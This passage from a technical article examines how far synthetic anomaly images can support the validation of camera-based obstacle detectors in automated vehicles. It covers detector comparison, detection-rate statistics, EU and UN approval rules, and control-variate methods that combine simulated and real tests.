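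D = (A_pasted − B_pasted) − (A_photographed − B_photographed),

where each term is an AP. If pasting made the task ten points easier for every detector, D would be zero and the ranking would stay the same. Between Static and Lost and Found, D is about 30 points for RPL and RbA trained on pasted COCO objects, because RPL leads by 17.4 on one and trails by 12.5 on the other. That figure mixes the effects of pasting, size, position and streets. With matched scenes, it would mainly reflect the pasting.

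The experiment should include detectors with and without outlier training, and estimate the uncertainty of D by resampling whole scenes, since neighbouring pixels are not independent. It could then vary one condition at a time, for example by repeating everything at night or moving the object farther away. For safety, it could use only objects that people can place on a road, such as sofas, which excludes hazards such as a charging moose.

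No published dataset appears to contain all four versions of the same objects. POC uses the same kinds of object and the same generator on different streets, but has no photographed counterpart. Maag and colleagues use both rendered and real obstacles, but the objects and streets differ between the two sets, and they test only one detector. Loiseau and colleagues compare real and generated cars, but cars are a known class.

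Among the real datasets, ISSU comes closest, because Laskar and colleagues designed it to vary region, camera and lighting separately. It has 103 video clips of real anomalies, averaging 8.5 seconds, with about ten labelled frames each. The clips were cut from longer recordings, so other frames may show nearly the same street without the object. Researchers could insert similar objects into those frames and compare detectors on the edited frames and the original clips, without closing a road.

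## What synthetic anomaly results can support in validating an automated vehicle

A developer who has tested a detector on pasted, rendered or generated anomalies might draw any of four conclusions, some of which require far more additional assumptions than others.

| Claim | Premises linking it to a synthetic result | Does rank agreement help? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector has a particular fault | The failure comes from the object or scene, not from the editing or a wrong label | No |
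| Detector A is better than detector B | A's lead carries over to real photographs | Yes, directly |
| The detector finds a stated share of anomalies on real roads | Error rates match, or the difference is known; the test has the same mix of objects and scenes as the road | Hardly |
| The vehicle is safe enough | The detection rate holds; the developer also knows how often anomalies occur, what the other sensors miss and how the car reacts | No |

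### Finding a fault

One confirmed case is enough to prove that a detector has a fault. If it misses a pasted mattress on a wet road, the developer can check the result by laying a real mattress on a wet test track and driving towards it. Rank agreement doesn't matter because the claim concerns a single detector, so even a test set that ranked detectors at random could expose a real weakness.

The failure may also be an artefact of how the image was made. Suppose the blending shifts a brown cow's colours towards the grey of the asphalt, and the detector misses the cow. Real cows keep their colour, so this miss may never happen on a road. The developer can paste the same cow into the same place without the colour shift. If the detector now finds it, it may still miss real objects that match the road, which the developer can test with a concrete block on a test track. Wrong labels can also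 make a correct detector appear to fail. For example, a generator may paint a car instead of the requested object, and if the program still labels the car as an anomaly, the detector is marked wrong for treating it as normal.

Passing a synthetic test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the detector may have found a pasted mattress by the edges left from pasting and could still miss a real one.

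### Choosing between two detectors

Rank agreement is directly relevant to this choice, but it is an average over many detectors, so the developer also has to assume that the two candidates resemble those detectors. This assumption is risky when both candidates are strong or one was trained on edited images, because the measured agreement between Static and Lost and Found is much lower among outlier-trained detectors than overall.

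The metric also has to suit the decision. A method with higher AP won't necessarily produce fewer false alarms at the threshold the car will use.

### Stating a detection rate

Two test sets can rank detectors identically and still give very different error rates, as three invented detectors show:

| Detector | Synthetic anomalies missed | Real anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
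| C | 4% | 40% |

Spearman's and Pearson's correlations between detectors' error rates on synthetic and real anomalies can both be exactly 1 even if every detector misses real anomalies at ten times the rate it misses synthetic ones. Neither coefficient changes when every error rate on one set is multiplied by ten or increased by the same amount. Even a perfect correlation across detectors therefore can't establish a detection rate on real anomalies.

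Even perfectly realistic images can give the wrong detection rate if their mix of objects differs from the mix on the road. Suppose a detector finds 99% of animals but only 60% of lost cargo. It would find about 95% of the objects in a test set of 90% animals and 10% lost cargo, but only about 72% on a road where the obstacles are 30% animals and 70% lost cargo.

A threshold chosen on synthetic data also has to work on real data. The detector that did about equally well on CARLA-WildLife and its real counterpart used a different threshold on each, but a car needs a single threshold that works everywhere.

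Measuring the miss rate directly takes many real encounters. Even if the detector misses nothing, a developer needs 299 independent encounters to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of anomalies, because a detector that misses 1% would still catch all 299 with a probability of just under 5% (0.99^299). Existing photographs provide fewer independent encounters than there are images, because many show the same scene. Chan and colleagues count 1,203 test images in the original Lost and Found, but only 13 different scenes.

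### Showing that the vehicle is safe enough

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated parking. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, discusses an example threshold of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

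An invented calculation shows what a developer would need to know besides the camera detector's miss rate. Assume that:

- the car meets a dangerous unfamiliar object once in 10,000 hours
- the camera detector misses 10% of these objects
- the other sensors miss 1% of the objects that the camera misses
- one in ten of the resulting collisions kills someone

The risk is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the threshold. But the sensors may fail on the same objects. A strip of black tyre is hard to see on dark asphalt and reflects little laser light. If the other sensors miss half of what the camera misses, the risk rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the threshold. The difference would not show up in any anomaly score computed from camera images alone. The threshold also has to cover deaths from all causes other than unfamiliar objects.

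The car must also detect an obstacle early enough to stop. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop, so detecting a sofa at 20 metres is too late. A still image can't show whether the car would have detected the sofa sooner.

False alarms are also a safety problem, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. The EU regulation includes a test in which the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a small branch or a manhole lid. A detector that flags every unfamiliar object could do well on anomaly benchmarks and still cause the car to fail this test.

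It is hardly feasible to prove the overall risk through test driving only. Even if nobody died, it would take about 30 million hours of driving to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. One car driving nonstop would need roughly 3,400 years.

The JRC therefore describes a simulation-based route. The manufacturer samples many scenarios, weights them by how often they occur, and includes statistical models of the system's limitations, such as sensor noise. A detector's miss rate for unfamiliar objects could be one of these limitations. The JRC warns that the result is valid only if the scenarios and the models of limitations are accurate and sufficiently complete. Synthetic anomalies could help to model the miss rate, but real data would have to confirm the model.

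### What regulations and standards require of simulation

The EU regulation accepts virtual tests as evidence if the manufacturer can show that its simulation is credible. An annex names five properties to assess:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and the risks of using it
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces the target data
- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need
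- **Fitness for purpose:** how well it suits the vehicle's operating conditions and the assessment

The manufacturer documents the evidence in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority reviews this and may run physical tests.

The annex sets no figure for how closely simulated results must match real ones. The manufacturer has to justify why its chosen tolerance suits the purpose of the test, estimate the uncertainty of the results, and add safety margins where the uncertainty makes them necessary. It may, but doesn't have to, use detection rate as a metric, for example by comparing how often a detector misses rendered and photographed objects.

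The annex mentions camera models only in a list of components that a manufacturer may validate, along with radar, lidar, steering and brakes. The manufacturer may instead validate the integrated system. The annex has no specific test for image realism or giveaway cues.

The regulation requires only limited testing for unexpected obstacles. Where relevant to the vehicle's operating conditions, the tests include objects the vehicle can't drive over, such as a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or a fallen traffic sign. Manufacturers know these examples in advance and can train on them, so a pass doesn't show that the vehicle would stop for something its network has never seen. The examples are only illustrative, though, so a tester could choose something stranger.

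Unknown objects also make the credibility assessment harder. The annex requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation performs the same way outside them, but a close match between a rendered and a real dustbin is little evidence that a detector will respond to a rendered mirror lying on the road as it would to a real one.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated parking and left the annex on simulation credibility unchanged. Several of its collision tests use the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, so the object is chosen for its size rather than its novelty.

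The UN has taken a similar path. Its New Assessment/Test Method also includes a credibility assessment for virtual tests. The method's validation guidelines came before the UN's vehicle forum in 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The forum has since adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They come in two versions:

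- **UN Regulation No. 185** is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.
- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26** has to pass through national procedures first. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each signatory considers whether to adopt all or part of it, and can decline.

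According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both versions rely more on safety management, monitoring after launch and a safety case than on strict test methods and pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds that simulation tools must be credible and their limits understood. A manufacturer that relied on generated anomalies would therefore have to argue that its images are realistic enough to support its claim.

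Under a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), authorities could also run confirmatory tests virtually themselves, if the tests stay within the scope and capability of the simulation. The details are still developing. Draft guidance covers frameworks for simulation credibility, and a workshop on applying the two regulations first met in October 2026.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that vehicles must avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects, and that regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Engineers can foresee some objects that a network has no class for. For example, mattresses fall off vans, but Cityscapes has no mattress class. Requiring foreseeable scenarios can therefore bring many anomalies into the tests, but not those that nobody thought of.

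The main international standards divide the problem by cause. According to the JRC, ISO 26262 covers hardware and electronics failures, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A detector that works as designed but misses a sofa falls under ISO 21448. The JRC counts unknown scenarios among these hazards and refers readers to the standard for advice on sampling scenarios. ISO 26262 matters for simulation mainly because it requires developers to qualify some of their tools, a principle that the EU annex builds on.

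UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case for autonomous products. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, so it doesn't specify how many synthetic anomalies a detector has to find. Developers have to defend their simulation evidence as part of the safety case.

### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

Simulated tests can make a small number of real tests more informative without replacing them. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, an established statistical method. It pairs each of n real tests with a simulation of the same scene, then simulates k more scenes drawn from the same range of conditions.

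Let F̄ be the average real result, Ḡ the average simulated result for the same n scenes, and Ḡ′ the average over the k extra scenes. The estimate of real performance is

F̄ − β(Ḡ − Ḡ′).

If the n scenes were harder than usual in simulation, they were probably harder than usual in reality too. The formula corrects for this, and β sets the strength of the correction.

With a very large number of extra simulations, Ḡ′ is almost exact. The variance of the estimate is then 1/n times

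Var(F − βG) = Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G).

This is lowest when β = Cov(F, G) / Var(G), which leaves (1 − r²) Var(F), where r is the correlation between real and simulated results. With a limited number of simulations, the best β is smaller by a factor of k / (k + n), and the variance is

(1 − r² × k / (k + n)) × Var(F) / n.

Suppose a developer places 100 objects on real roads and simulates the same 100 scenes. The detector misses 20 real objects and 20 simulated ones, and in 16 scenes it misses both. Both variances are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the covariance is 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the correlation r is 0.75. In 10,000 further simulated scenes, the detector misses 16%. The 100 scenes were evidently harder than average, so the estimated real miss rate drops from 20% to 17%.

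The variance falls to 44% of its original value, which cuts the standard error from 4.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Reaching that precision with real tests alone would take about 226 of them. More simulation could reduce the variance only to 1 − 0.75² = 43.75% of its original value, because the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the real and simulated results.

The simulated system needs to fail in the same scenes as the real one, but its error rate can be different. If the simulator raises the miss rate by five points in every scene, that error cancels when the formula subtracts Ḡ′ from Ḡ. In the formula, r is a correlation across scenes for one detector, so the correlation of 0.8 that Loiseau and colleagues found across 40 networks can't be used as r.

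A large difference in error rates can still limit the benefit. Suppose a detector misses 1% of objects on real roads and 10% in simulation, and every real miss is also a simulated one. Even then, r² is only 0.09, so the variance falls by at most 9%. The correlation is also hard to estimate, since 100 real tests would produce about one miss. A continuous measure, such as the distance at which the detector first finds the object, may work better.

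Luo and colleagues reconstructed recorded drives in a simulator and compared the car's closest distance to another vehicle in the real and simulated versions. Using 781 extra simulations alongside 138 real intersection events reduced the variance by 83%. Matching that precision with real tests alone would have taken 807 events. This large reduction depended on a correlation of 0.995 between the real and simulated distances. The correlation was probably so high in part because the reconstruction copies the other vehicles' positions from the recording. Detecting an unfamiliar object depends much more on fine details of the image, so such a high correlation seems unlikely for camera detectors.

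For a four-legged robot, by contrast, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 paired tests to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance was only 6% lower than with real tests alone, partly because those 50 pairs could not count towards the estimate.

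Public anomaly sets don't allow this calculation because their images are not paired. Static and Lost and Found show different objects in different streets, so no real result F corresponds to a particular synthetic result G, and their covariance can't be computed. Because the two sets are drawn independently, their averages also vary independently, so the best β is zero and the synthetic images don't make the real estimate more precise. The extra synthetic scenes would also have to come from the same distribution as the real ones, and scenes with sofas on façades clearly do not.

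The matched scenes proposed earlier, with a photographed object and an artificial copy in the same place, would provide the missing pairs. A developer could then generate thousands more scenes with the same range of objects, distances and weather.

Control variates can also help when testers deliberately pick dangerous scenarios. If p is how often a scenario occurs on the road and q is how often it occurs in the test, each result is weighted by p/q so that over-represented scenarios don't distort the average. These weights can make the estimate noisy, and *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) reduces that noise by subtracting a control function from the weighted results. For anomalies, p is hard to estimate, because hardly anyone knows how often a car will meet a mattress, and the frequency of objects nobody has thought of is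 even harder to know.

Luo and colleagues also point out that their method estimates average performance, not performance in the rare extreme cases that matter most for safety. It assumes that real and simulated scenes are random samples from the conditions of interest, but test drives tend to concentrate on interesting or critical scenes.

### Could generated images replace real tests?

Loiseau and colleagues call for much more testing with generated images, because image generators can produce rare scenes on request. They acknowledge earlier criticism, in particular a finding that robustness to synthetic image changes hardly transfers to natural changes, but argue that generators have since improved enough to make virtual tests meaningful.

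The weather and location experiments give partial support. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the larger SDXL raised the correlation with real results from 0.71 to 0.93 for Indian streets and from 0.77 to 0.89 for fog. The change made little difference at night and slightly lowered the correlation for snow, from 0.85 to 0.82. These figures come from labelling known classes, so they don't show that SDXL would produce better test anomalies.

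Generated images also helped with calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence to match how often it is right. Calibrating on generated images improved this match for 72.5% of the 40 networks on real Indian streets and for more than 90% in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Real images worked better, but they may not exist for the conditions a developer needs.

According to the same study, about 500 generated images are enough for a stable correlation. Stability only means that further images from the same generator would barely change the result. If the generator draws every wet road too bright, adding more images will not correct the error.

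Chan and colleagues criticize synthetic anomalies as unrealistic and unrepresentative. Better generators may fix the first problem but not the second, because someone still has to write the prompts, and an image that looks flawless can show the wrong objects in the wrong places. Testing a detector on a list of 42 objects can't show how it handles objects that the people who wrote the list didn't think of.

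Real photographs avoid the artefacts of editing, but benchmarks built from them, like sets of generated images, are not random samples of what a car will meet. The photographs in RoadAnomaly21 come from the web, where people upload what they think is worth showing. For RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues chose and placed the obstacles themselves. They also excluded 85 photographs taken at night or in extreme weather from their experiments because of the strong domain shift.

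A sound estimate of the detection rate, from real or generated tests, would need records of which objects vehicles meet and how often. Some of these records may come from vehicles already in service. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant events every year. If they change a system to fix a newly found, significant safety problem, they must report it within a month and describe any scenario they had not anticipated. Developers could use such reports to decide which objects to generate and how to weight them, but an object that the vehicle never detected may not appear in the reports unless it caused a collision.
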